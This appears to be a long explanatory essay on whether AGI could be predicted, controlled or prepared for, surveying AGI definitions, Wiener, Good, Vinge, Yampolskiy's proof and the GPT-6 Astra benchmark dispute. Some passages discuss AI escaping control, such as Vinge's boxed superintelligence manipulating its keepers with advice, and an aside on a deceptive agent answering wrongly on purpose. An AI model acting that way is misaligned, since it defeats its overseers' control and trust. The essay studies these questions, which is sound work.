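# Whether artificial general intelligence could be predicted, controlled and prepared for

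## The argument and the words it uses

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Definitions differ, and much of the disagreement about AGI depends on which one a speaker has in mind. Superintelligence means a system far better than any human at nearly all cognitive work. An essay from Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all declared AGI to be their goal. That gives some urgency to the old question of whether people can predict what such a system would do, control it, or at least prepare for it.

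Some people think artificial general intelligence (AGI) could not be predicted, controlled or prepared for. A few go further and say that a system people could prepare for should not be called AGI. Others think people can predict what matters about such systems and can manage them.

Most of the AI systems that lead people to ask this question today are language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. A language model is a program that computes which piece of text is likely to follow the text it is given. Developers adjust its billions of numerical settings against a very large body of writing until its predictions are good, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop and connects to tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model outputs an action, and the software carries it out and feeds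 the result back in as new text. This repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may act on a mistake, for example by sending an email, before anyone notices. Developers don't write the behaviour of chatbots or agents line by line, which is part of why these systems can surprise them.

### The premises

Spelled out, the argument that AGI lies beyond prediction, control and preparation has four premises:

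1. AGI would be more capable than the people who try to predict it.
2. A less capable predictor cannot predict a more capable agent.
3. People cannot control what they cannot predict.
4. People cannot prepare for what they can neither predict nor control.

So people cannot prepare for AGI, and anything they can prepare for is not AGI.

The argument is valid as long as each word keeps the same meaning throughout. "Predict" is the word most likely to shift. It can mean saying in advance which particular steps an agent will take (action prediction) or what result it will bring about (outcome prediction). A beginner playing a chess grandmaster cannot name the grandmaster's next move but can be quite sure of losing. The best-known defence of the second premise concerns only actions. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offered a proof that people cannot precisely and consistently predict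 the specific actions of a smarter system, though he granted that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. The third premise seems to require that outcomes be unpredictable too, because anyone trying to control a system cares mainly about the outcome, which may be predictable even when the actions are not.

People also use "unpredictable" to describe the date of AGI's arrival. *AGI as a Black Swan Event*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats AGI as a possible black swan, a momentous event that forecasters fail to see coming, and suggests that its date could then be very difficult or even impossible to predict. That may well be right, but it is a point about the pace of human research and doesn't support the idea that a weaker mind cannot predict a stronger one. It would hold even if the eventual system were no cleverer than its makers.

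Whether the opening premise, that the system would be more capable than people, is true depends on how the system is defined. A system that matches people is not more capable than they are, and a laboratory with several hundred researchers and good instruments is more capable than any one of its members. The premise is true almost by definition for superintelligence, but it holds for AGI only if a writer makes greater capability part of the definition. The physicist Anthony Aguirre does this in Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, where full AGI "by its very nature" adds to the Earth a new species of intelligence with greater capability than humans have.

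"Control" can also mean more or less. In this subject it is people's ability to direct, correct or stop a system and have it comply, and that ability comes in degrees. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that people cannot *fully* control advanced AI. Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), written for general readers, left out "fully" and called control of superintelligence impossible. That is a much stronger claim. No driver has full control of a car on a wet road, but most get home safely. Whether partial control is good enough for AGI depends on how bad the remaining failures would be, which the argument as stated does not cover.

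The final premise gets the least defence of the four. Popular writing often assumes it without argument. In *The Only Realistic Prediction About AI and AGI*, Forero holds that the future of AI and AGI is unknowable and infers that discussing their effects on us is pointless. That inference needs some reason why people who do not know what is coming can do nothing useful about it.

### A claim about the world and a claim about a word

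The argument's conclusion can be read as two claims. The substantive claim is that AGI, defined without reference to predictability, would be impossible to predict, control or prepare for. The definitional claim is that a system one can prepare for does not count as AGI.

If nobody can prepare for any AGI, then whatever somebody can prepare for is not an AGI. These two halves of the conclusion are logically equivalent, and both are claims about the world. But a speaker can also start using the second as a test for applying the word "AGI". The claim and the test are easy to confuse because the second half follows so directly from the first.

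"All swans are white" is equivalent to "anything that is not white is not a swan". Europeans gave up this generalisation when they met black swans in Australia. They could have kept it by refusing to call the black birds swans, but the sentence would then have given no information about birds. A believer in the argument would face the same choice if, after years of successful preparation, a system did most human cognitive work as well as people do. If the argument makes a substantive claim, that system is a counterexample and at least one premise is false. If the claim is true by definition, the system was never AGI, and no possible event could count against the view. The last step therefore turns a testable claim about machines into a definition, often without the speaker noticing. The definition is of little use to anyone deciding what to do, because the machine has the same effects whatever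 it is called.

Writers rarely state the definitional claim outright. The futurist David Wood comes close in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, where he describes the Singularity as the anticipated creation of AGI and then defines it by four elements, the last being outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee". By that definition, a foreseeable transition to AGI would not be the Singularity. But Wood is defining an event and its aftermath, and he does not rule out calling a system AGI if people foresaw its effects.

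*Worldview iPeople*, an entry in the Future Fund's essay contest on the prospects for AGI, distinguishes AI, which covers whatever people can explain and program, from AGI, which requires a mind with creativity and free will. But it also describes people programming an AGI once they understand minds well enough. A machine that people can explain could therefore still be an AGI, and its builders would know a good deal about what they had made.

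### Prediction, control and preparation in an earthquake

People can prepare for some events that they can neither predict nor control, such as earthquakes. Seismologists cannot name the day, place and size of the next large earthquake, and nobody can stop one, but cities near active faults have building codes that require engineers to design structures that sway without collapsing. A well-designed frame works whenever the earthquake comes. Preparation here means any step taken beforehand that improves the outcome, whether or not anyone foresaw the event in detail.

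If "predict" means naming the event in advance, earthquakes show that the fourth premise is false. A defender of the premise can fairly reply that the engineers do predict something, since they know roughly which regions shake, how often, and what shaking does to unreinforced brick. But if "predict" means having useful general knowledge of this kind, the second premise becomes much harder to believe, because people have such knowledge about agents more capable than themselves. A beginner at chess, for example, knows what a grandmaster is trying to do. The argument needs a single meaning of "predict" that makes both premises plausible, and neither of these meanings does.

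AGI differs from earthquakes in two ways that favour the pessimist. Engineers learned from earlier earthquakes, but there would be no earlier AGIs to learn from when the first one arrived. A capable agent with aims opposed to ours might also, in effect, search for the weakest points in our defences, which an earthquake cannot do. Someone could therefore adopt the narrower premise that people cannot prepare for an unpredictable and uncontrollable *adversary* who outclasses them. Earthquakes do not refute this more serious claim, but it requires an assumption about the system's aims that is not in the four premises.

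The Imagining the Digital Future essay calls the future of human resilience in the age of AI "unbelievably difficult to fathom", but still recommends taking the danger seriously, keeping wide margins for error, and building the capacity to adapt. These are the kinds of steps people take to prepare for earthquakes.

### Wiener and Good

People worried about losing control of machines before the term AGI existed. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage. The classic account of the link between control and prediction came nine years later from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines).

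In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that people did not put in. His evidence was a checkers program that learned from its past games. The simplest kind of game-playing machine scores each possible move by adding up quantities such as pieces gained and mobility, each with a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning machine pauses from time to time to review its past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning, and continues with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such machines could play markedly better than the person who had programmed them. The programmer had fixed the list of quantities but had not foreseen the tactics, or even the detailed weighting of the strategy. The line under the article's title reads,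 "As machines learn they may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers."

Wiener took this to mean that the machines had escaped their makers' "completely effective control". The example supports the more modest claim that the programmer could no longer foresee or dictate the machine's moves but could still switch it off.

His deeper worry was that people might understand a machine's behaviour too late to control it. He allowed that they may eventually be able to understand any machine they can build, but the understanding might come too late to help, as when a driver sees a wall too late to stop. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because no signal tells him where his limbs are. A working off switch does little for someone who does not know when to press it. On this account, control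 depends on timely information and a timely response. A long-range forecast is one way to make up for people's slowness, but slowing the machine down or watching it more closely might work as well.

Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere efficiently once a machine is running, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. He thus treated the loss of control, which is supposed to make preparation impossible, as a reason to prepare. Making a system's aims match what its developers or users intend is now called alignment.

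Wiener had a second argument that does not depend on prediction, so someone could reject everything in the four premises about prediction and still find it troubling. A slaveholder wants his slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." Wiener imagined a clever Greek slave who in practice controlled his less intelligent Roman master.

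The other founding text is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would then be the last invention people would ever need to make.

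Discussions of the subject rarely leave this passage out, as Gizmodo remarks, but people often forget its proviso that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thus accepted the first premise in its strongest form and still thought control conceivable. He made it depend on the machine's disposition and did not require people to foresee its moves. One can object that this is circular, since only someone who already trusts the machine has reason to believe its advice on how to control it. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, doubted the proviso for another reason, arguing that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good himself opened his paper by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

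### Who holds what

The most prominent people in the current debate accept different parts of the argument and disagree about what follows from the parts they share.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Aguirre both hold that people could not control full AGI and conclude that nobody should build it. Deciding not to build it is a step taken beforehand, so neither accepts the fourth premise as worded. Yampolskiy also wrote in 2019 that perfectly safe AI is impossible, but that people can still strive for safer AI because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

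The physicist David Deutsch agrees that an AGI could not be controlled and adds that it should not be. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) describes it as a person, entitled to rebel against anyone who enslaved it.

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that nobody can foresee where AI leads and that society should go ahead anyway. Yampolskiy starts from much the same doubt about foresight and gives the opposite advice, which suggests that very little follows from the doubt alone. They differ mostly over how bad the surprises could be and how much would be lost by stopping.

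Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the whole picture and expect AI to be manageable, as other powerful technologies have been. People who do expect upheaval can still reject the fatalism. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would pack a century of technological progress into a decade, and it separates the resulting challenges that can wait from those that need work now.

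## What counts as AGI, and whether a definition can settle the question

Most writers define AGI by what a system can do, some by how independently it acts, a few by whether it is a person, and others by how it affects the world. Whether people could prepare for AGI depends partly on the definition.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to a 1997 article on military technologies by Mark Gubrud. He described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term among computer scientists from 2001. They used it for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and neither their description nor Gubrud's includes predictability.

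### Performance

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and *The OpenAI Mission*, by company founders Brockman and Sutskever, has "automated systems" in place of "highly autonomous systems". A program that did most paid work but needed a person to approve every step would fit "automated" better than "highly autonomous".

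These definitions don't rule out preparation, and OpenAI's charter contains an example of it. In the charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI evidently thought that people could see AGI coming well enough to act, though one can doubt that a company would keep this promise.

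Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. For the higher levels, they compare a system with adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare its English prose only with that of fluent, literate people. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of these adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. "Superhuman" is the top level. To count as AGI at any level, a system must perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

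"Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI" in September 2023, because they were Competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks. It described Competent AGI as the best match for what many earlier writers meant by AGI, and Virtuoso AGI as a better match for the definition in OpenAI's charter. A system at the Competent level could therefore be AGI by Legg's definition and still be two levels short of it by OpenAI's. Each level was meant to come with its own list of new risks, so that people could plan for the next level while dealing with the current one.

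*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a single well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. The paper bases its scoring on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on ability tests. AI systems can earn up to 10 points for each of ten broad abilities from the theory, on tasks adapted from the ones psychologists give people. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%. It earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and nothing for storing new long-term memories.

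The paper acknowledges the score's weaknesses. Equal weights are one choice among many, and a system could score 90% while being unable to remember anything new, which would cripple it. The paper recommends publishing the whole profile of abilities along with the total. The profile is also more useful to anyone preparing for AGI, since an employer or a security agency cares about particular abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later proposal that builds on the DeepMind levels, argues that existing efforts still don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare systems robustly with people.

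A system that only matched a well-educated adult would still be harder to prepare for than the adults societies already deal with. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, points out that developers could copy such a system along with everything it had learned, and could run it faster by adding computing power. Ten million copies of a system that matched a competent accountant would need more preparation than one, even if no single copy did anything an accountant could not.

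### Autonomy

Aguirre also requires independence, defining AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He reserves "full" AGI for systems that perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and admits that no human meets this standard. "Partial" AGI performs most tasks at expert level but has limited autonomy, and "weak" AGI performs at the level of an average person. He counted OpenAI's o1 and similar language models as weak AGI and thought that most users experienced them as a "smart but limited temp worker".

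By that weakest definition, AGI had arrived by early 2025 and people had adapted to it without much trouble, so the substantive claim is false for weak AGI.

Full AGI is a harder case. Aguirre thinks nobody could control it and that people shouldn't build it, but he can still describe in advance much of what it would do. He writes that in the hands of a crime syndicate, it could hack, impersonate and blackmail thousands of victims at once while keeping up with law enforcement. A police force that read this would know roughly what to prepare for, but might still not be prepared.

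Aguirre makes unpredictability part of the definition only for superintelligence, which he calls "by definition unpredictable by us". He says we can still get a sense of it, and suggests as a bare minimum a large number of well-coordinated AGIs running at 100 times human speed. So he uses "unpredictable" in a sense that still lets people say something useful about superintelligence.

### Personhood

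Some writers, including Deutsch, think that a machine is not generally intelligent unless it is a person. Forero defines AGI similarly: "By definition, an AGI is like a human: unpredictable, creative, and autonomous." Forero adds that if developers could make such a system care about people, it would be a mere AI, which acts within preset parameters, and not an AGI.

This comes closer to the definitional claim than Wood's definition of the Singularity, although Forero applies his definition to making a system care, not to preparing for one. He compares an AGI to a rebellious child, which weakens the case for his fatalism. Parents can neither predict nor fully control their children, but they save for school fees and put gates on the stairs. Adults are also unpredictable, creative and autonomous, and societies have courts and contracts to deal with them. Such arrangements might fail with a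 person far more capable than everyone else, but they would fail because of the capability, and a machine with the same abilities would cause the same problem even if it were not a person.

Forero's division also has no category for the systems people use now. Developers do not set a language model's behaviour in advance, so it is not an "AI" in his sense, but few people would call it a free and creative person either.

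Morris and colleagues define AGI by capabilities and leave out consciousness for a practical reason. Scientists do not agree on how to tell whether a machine is conscious, so nobody could tell whether a machine met a definition that required consciousness. A machine that could run a company would call for much the same preparations whether or not it was conscious, though people might also have moral obligations to it if it were.

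### Effect

One can also define AGI by its effects on the world, such as how much money it makes, which can be checked in financial records. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They reject this definition because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also generate billions. Morris and colleagues describe a related test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an AI is given $100,000 to see whether it can turn the money into $1 million over several months.

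The argument about preparation depends on a stranger effect, the failure of prediction itself. Vinge's singularity is the classic version. Even if people can foresee nothing beyond a certain event, they can still act before it happens. For example, someone writing a will can choose a sensible executor without knowing how the heirs will live in thirty years.

Mainstream work contains less dramatic versions of the same idea. Morris and colleagues note that people typically associate AGI with "emergent" capabilities, meaning those the developer did not explicitly anticipate. Their own criteria for a good definition do not include emergence. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), expects the emergent behaviours of AI to become "increasingly difficult to predict". He plans to prepare for this by releasing systems step by step, so that society can learn from each one before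 the next arrives.

### Different definitions, different dates

Forecasts of AGI's arrival differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. The medians below come from three sources. The earliest two appeared on the list of AGI questions at Metaculus, a forecasting website, on 26 July 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) surveyed a panel of experts, along with superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites the figures in the last two rows from expert surveys.

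| What forecasters were dating | Median date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | Metaculus |
| The "first general AI system" | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | Surveys in Aguilera Briones |
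| Full automation of labour | 2116 | Surveys in Aguilera Briones |

The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median forecast was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI exists.

Definitions do not explain all of these gaps, because the groups of forecasters differ and some may expect faster progress. The last two rows also sound almost identical but are 69 years apart, which probably has as much to do with how people answer survey questions as with machines. But the Metaculus forecasts are four years apart even though they come from a single website. A minister who hears "AGI in 2028" from one adviser and "AGI in 2050" from another should ask what each means by AGI before concluding that they disagree about the pace of AI.

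AGI may not arrive on a single date. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes a 2024 interview in which Altman said that he no longer thinks of AGI as "a moment in time" and that people will probably disagree about even the year. If he is right, there will be no particular day on which to judge whether people were ready.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

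Such a disagreement broke out in September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, an AI model. Much of it concerned the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks, and the ARC-AGI benchmarks are based on this definition. ARC-AGI-3 places an AI in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published on 3 September, gives Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

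Astra achieved both scores, but with different harnesses, the software that turns a model into an agent. It scored 62.7% with a standard harness that favours no company, and the foundation treats this as the score to use when comparing models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the text available to the model as it works.

OpenAI said Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, disputed the label, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026).

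Which score matters depends on the definition. If AGI is a system that gets work done, as in OpenAI's charter, then the surrounding software is part of the system and the higher score is relevant. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably be more suspicious of that score. They describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to make up for a missing ability, for example by rereading an enormous amount of text because it cannot store memories. They also treat the abstract reasoning that the ARC-AGI benchmarks measure as part of only one of their ten abilities, so even a perfect score would leave most of their definition untested.

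In 2022, Marcus defined AGI as flexible and general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He proposed five tests, including understanding a novel, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. The kitchen test is arguably unfair to software without a body, but anyone can check Astra against these tests. Marcus published them four years before Astra came out, so a sceptic who relies on them is not changing the criteria to exclude it.

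More evidence may not end this kind of dispute. Aguilera Briones used five families of definition to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the performance-based family supported it. He chose and scored the definitions himself, using evidence from before Astra, so the exercise illustrates his argument more than it tests it. His explanation is still plausible. "Intelligence" is partly a term of appraisal, like "art" or "democracy", and people who agree on all the facts about a system can still disagree about whether it deserves the word. This seems right for systems with uneven abilities, though there would be much less to argue about if a system passed every proposed test.

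The AGI label itself has practical effects where a contract or law refers to it. Aguilera Briones observes that whoever sets the definition also decides when AGI has arrived, which can move company valuations and trigger regulation. *The wicked nature of AGI* (2025) lists the lack of a definitive formulation among the things that make AGI hard to govern. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to specify the abilities that worry them. OpenAI could take precautions with Astra without first deciding whether it was AGI. Two days before the release began, the company classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

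### Making unreadiness part of the definition

Definitions of AGI based on performance or autonomy include no condition about whether people are prepared for it. To make "nobody can prepare for AGI" true by definition, one has to add that condition and call a system AGI if it is highly capable *and* nobody can prepare for it. As with the white swans, the claim is then true whatever machines people build, and gives no information about any of them.

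The added condition also makes the word very hard to apply. Suppose a company announces a system that does all office work as well as people do. Under this definition, nobody can say whether the system is AGI until they find out whether people can prepare for it, which is what they wanted to know.

Readiness also varies between people and over time. A bank that has repaired the flaws in its software may be ready for an AI that breaks into computers, while a hospital that has put off the work is not. Under a definition based on readiness, the same AI would be AGI for the hospital but not for the bank, and it would stop being AGI for the hospital once the repairs were finished, even though the AI had not changed. Morris and colleagues argue that AGI should not depend on whether anyone has deployed the system, because legal and social obstacles would then affect the answer. Making the answer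 depend on other people's readiness would be worse.

A defender could reply that AGI means a system nobody could *ever* prepare for, however much warning they had. This avoids the problem with the bank and the hospital. But it excludes a system that surprises the whole world next year and does enormous damage, if people could have prepared for it with ten years' notice. Most people who worry about AGI would want the term to cover it.

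When someone saves a claim by redefining its terms, philosophers call the move "no true Scotsman", a name that comes from Antony Flew. In a common version of the story, a man says that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. When he meets one who does, he replies that no *true* Scotsman would.

People have similarly long refused to call something "AI" once machines can do it. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI "continually shift" as AI masters tasks that people once thought required human intellect. Some of this shifting is reasonable. Many people used to think that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, but they learned otherwise when programmers built chess programs that could do nothing else. Morris and colleagues drop the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, for a similar reason, because it often shows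 how easy people are to fool.

Someone who abandons a test in this way should be able to say what the machine that passed it still lacks. The chess program, for example, could not hold a conversation or plan a holiday. "We turned out to be ready for it" does not name anything the machine lacks.

### A more charitable reading

The slogan that anything one can prepare for isn't AGI has no canonical author, so its intended meaning can't be checked. The most charitable reading is that people tend to prepare for a weaker system than the one that arrives, because they imagine the next AI as a slightly better version of the current one and write rules for that. On this reading, people who feel ready for AGI have probably underestimated it.

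There is some evidence for this empirical claim. Even by the more cautious measure, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. A plan made in March 2026 on the assumption that AI agents would keep failing in unfamiliar environments was out of date by September.

But people also overestimate how dangerous a system is. Altman recalls that OpenAI was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, because it was unsure how the release would affect society. Weights are the numerical settings that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. He now calls that worry misplaced.

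Some preparation is also still useful when planners underestimate a system. A hospital that rehearsed for a smaller epidemic than the one it got still has masks and trained staff. The slogan remains sensible as advice to write down the abilities a plan assumes and to check whether the plan would still work against a much stronger system. That advice also applies to Altman's own strategy of releasing systems step by step. People learn from these releases only if the steps are small enough, and after a large jump they might be ready only for the previous model.

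### Lindsay and Mueller

Two scholars at Georgia Tech, Jon Lindsay and Milton Mueller, object to the idea of AGI itself. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) argues that stories about AGI contradict themselves and can therefore support any conclusion. He relies on the principle of explosion in logic. Suppose that P and not-P are both true. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true for any Q, such as "the world will end". But not-P is also true, which rules out P, so Q must be true.

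Lindsay's main example is a book on AI by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie. They write that AI will become a key determinant of world order, and also that it is a destabilising force. They expect leaders will no longer be able to trust their best intelligence, and also that machines will kill with great precision.

These pairs are in tension but not contradictory. Nuclear weapons shaped the order of the Cold War and threatened to destroy it, and leaders can doubt their intelligence reports while owning very accurate missiles. Lindsay also describes some technologists who promise abundance and others who predict extinction. The two groups contradict each other, but the principle of explosion, that anything follows from a contradiction, applies only if someone accepts both claims. His complaint is fairer as an objection to vagueness. If a story about AGI is loose enough to fit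 both order and chaos, no event could count against it, and the definitional claim has the same fault.

He also argues that technology companies and defence contractors profit from both the hopes and the fears. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly says AGI's promised effects on society are central to the companies' sales pitch to investors. That is a good reason to check the companies' claims, though they may still be true.

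Lindsay defines AGI as a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, and he estimates that the chance of it appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 is approximately zero. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) is about as demanding, requiring an AI to perform all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans". A system could fall well short of that and still do most office work. Lindsay accepts that AI will outperform people at many specific tasks, so someone who agreed with his estimate would still have a lot to prepare for.

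Mueller regards AGI as an unscientific myth. The subtitle of his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls it an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), which summarises an earlier version of the argument, lists three fallacies behind the fear of AGI: that a machine could have general intelligence akin to a human's, that machines have humanlike goals and a drive for self-preservation, and that superior calculating ability brings power.

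His view of general intelligence has some support. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) calls "human-level" generality ill-defined and describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised capabilities. It proposes aiming instead for AI that quickly learns important new tasks, including tasks that people cannot do, but it does not conclude that very powerful AI is an illusion.

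The charge that the concept is unscientific is harder to defend. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that psychologists who study mental testing have a definition of general intelligence, and that AI researchers have mostly argued about the subject without referring to it. The definition starts from the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. It may not suit machines, whose abilities are much more uneven, but researchers can find out by testing them, and Hendrycks and colleagues have begun to do so.

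Mueller's complaint about distraction is stronger, since a government that waits for "AGI" could miss a dangerous system that nobody calls AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues define several such systems separately, including an AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can carry out sophisticated cyber campaigns against power grids, and note that some could arrive before AGI. A health ministry can stock vaccines and a grid operator can repair its software without deciding whether general intelligence exists.

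## Predicting an agent smarter than the predictor

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, encountered the problem of predicting a greater mind when he tried to write a story about one. The editor John Campbell rejected the story with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers who imagine an intelligence greater than their own soon become unable to extrapolate. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, reprints his account of the episode.

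In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he made the same claim about the real future. He expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Once it happened, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully had noticed the problem early, because they already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

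Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", which would differ from us in kind, as we differ from dogs. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of living.

But the essay also contains confident predictions about such minds. Vinge argued that nobody could keep even a weakly superhuman one locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, he thought, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. He predicted the escape without knowing what the advice would be.

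Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, later gave the name Vinge's Principle to a narrower claim about an agent's individual moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves. Programmers who want a superhuman chess program therefore have to give up being able to predict its exact moves unaided.

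Vinge's Law applies the same idea to fiction. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Novelists can get around this a little, because they can spend a week on a reply that the detective makes in a second, and they already know who committed the crime. Time and inside knowledge can partly make up for a lack of intelligence, and people who study an AI system may have both.

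### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy turned the Deep Blue argument into a proof by contradiction about superintelligence:

1. Suppose that some person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predict the superintelligence would do.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is.
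4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

The argument works only if "accurately predict" means predicting every decision. Someone who foresaw 95 out of 100 of a superintelligence's decisions, but had no idea about the other five, would not be as smart as the superintelligence, so there would be no contradiction. The proof shows that people cannot predict everything such a system does, which is a much weaker claim than that they cannot predict anything it does.

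A pessimist can reply that the five unforeseen decisions are the most worrying because they show the system's superiority. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument, because the proof applies equally to a surprising way to take over a power station and a surprising way to lay out a spreadsheet.

Many decisions are also easy to predict however clever the agent is. A superintelligence that wants to give the right answer will say that seven times eight is 56. When a grandmaster's king is in check and there is only one legal move, a beginner who knows the rules can predict the move with certainty. Being smarter makes an agent's choice harder to guess only where the predictor cannot see which option is best. (An agent that wanted to deceive might get an easy sum wrong on purpose, so even these predictions assume something about its aims.)

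The third step fails if the predictor has help. Arbital limits Vinge's Principle to prediction "without machine aid", and a reader's comment below the entry explains why. In principle, a person could do all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and get its exact moves without being any good at chess. This would be hopeless in practice, since a billion chess positions at one per second would take about 32 years. But a laboratory can much more quickly run a copy of the system on another computer, give it the same input and see what it does.

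The proof can be saved by counting the person and the copy together as being as smart as the system, but then it no longer applies to AI developers, because they have copies. The real difficulties are practical. The copy has to receive the same input as the original, which is hard to arrange when the input includes how other people will react. If the system chooses partly at random, the copy may choose differently. And if the copy runs no faster than the original, the prediction may come too late to be useful, which was Wiener's worry about fast machines.

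People can also predict useful things about an answer that they could not have found themselves. Suppose someone asks a machine for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. They may not know the numbers, but they can predict that a competent and honest machine will give two whose product is 8,051. If it answers 83 and 97, they can check with one multiplication. Finding the answer takes longer than checking it, and for numbers hundreds of digits long the difference is enormous.

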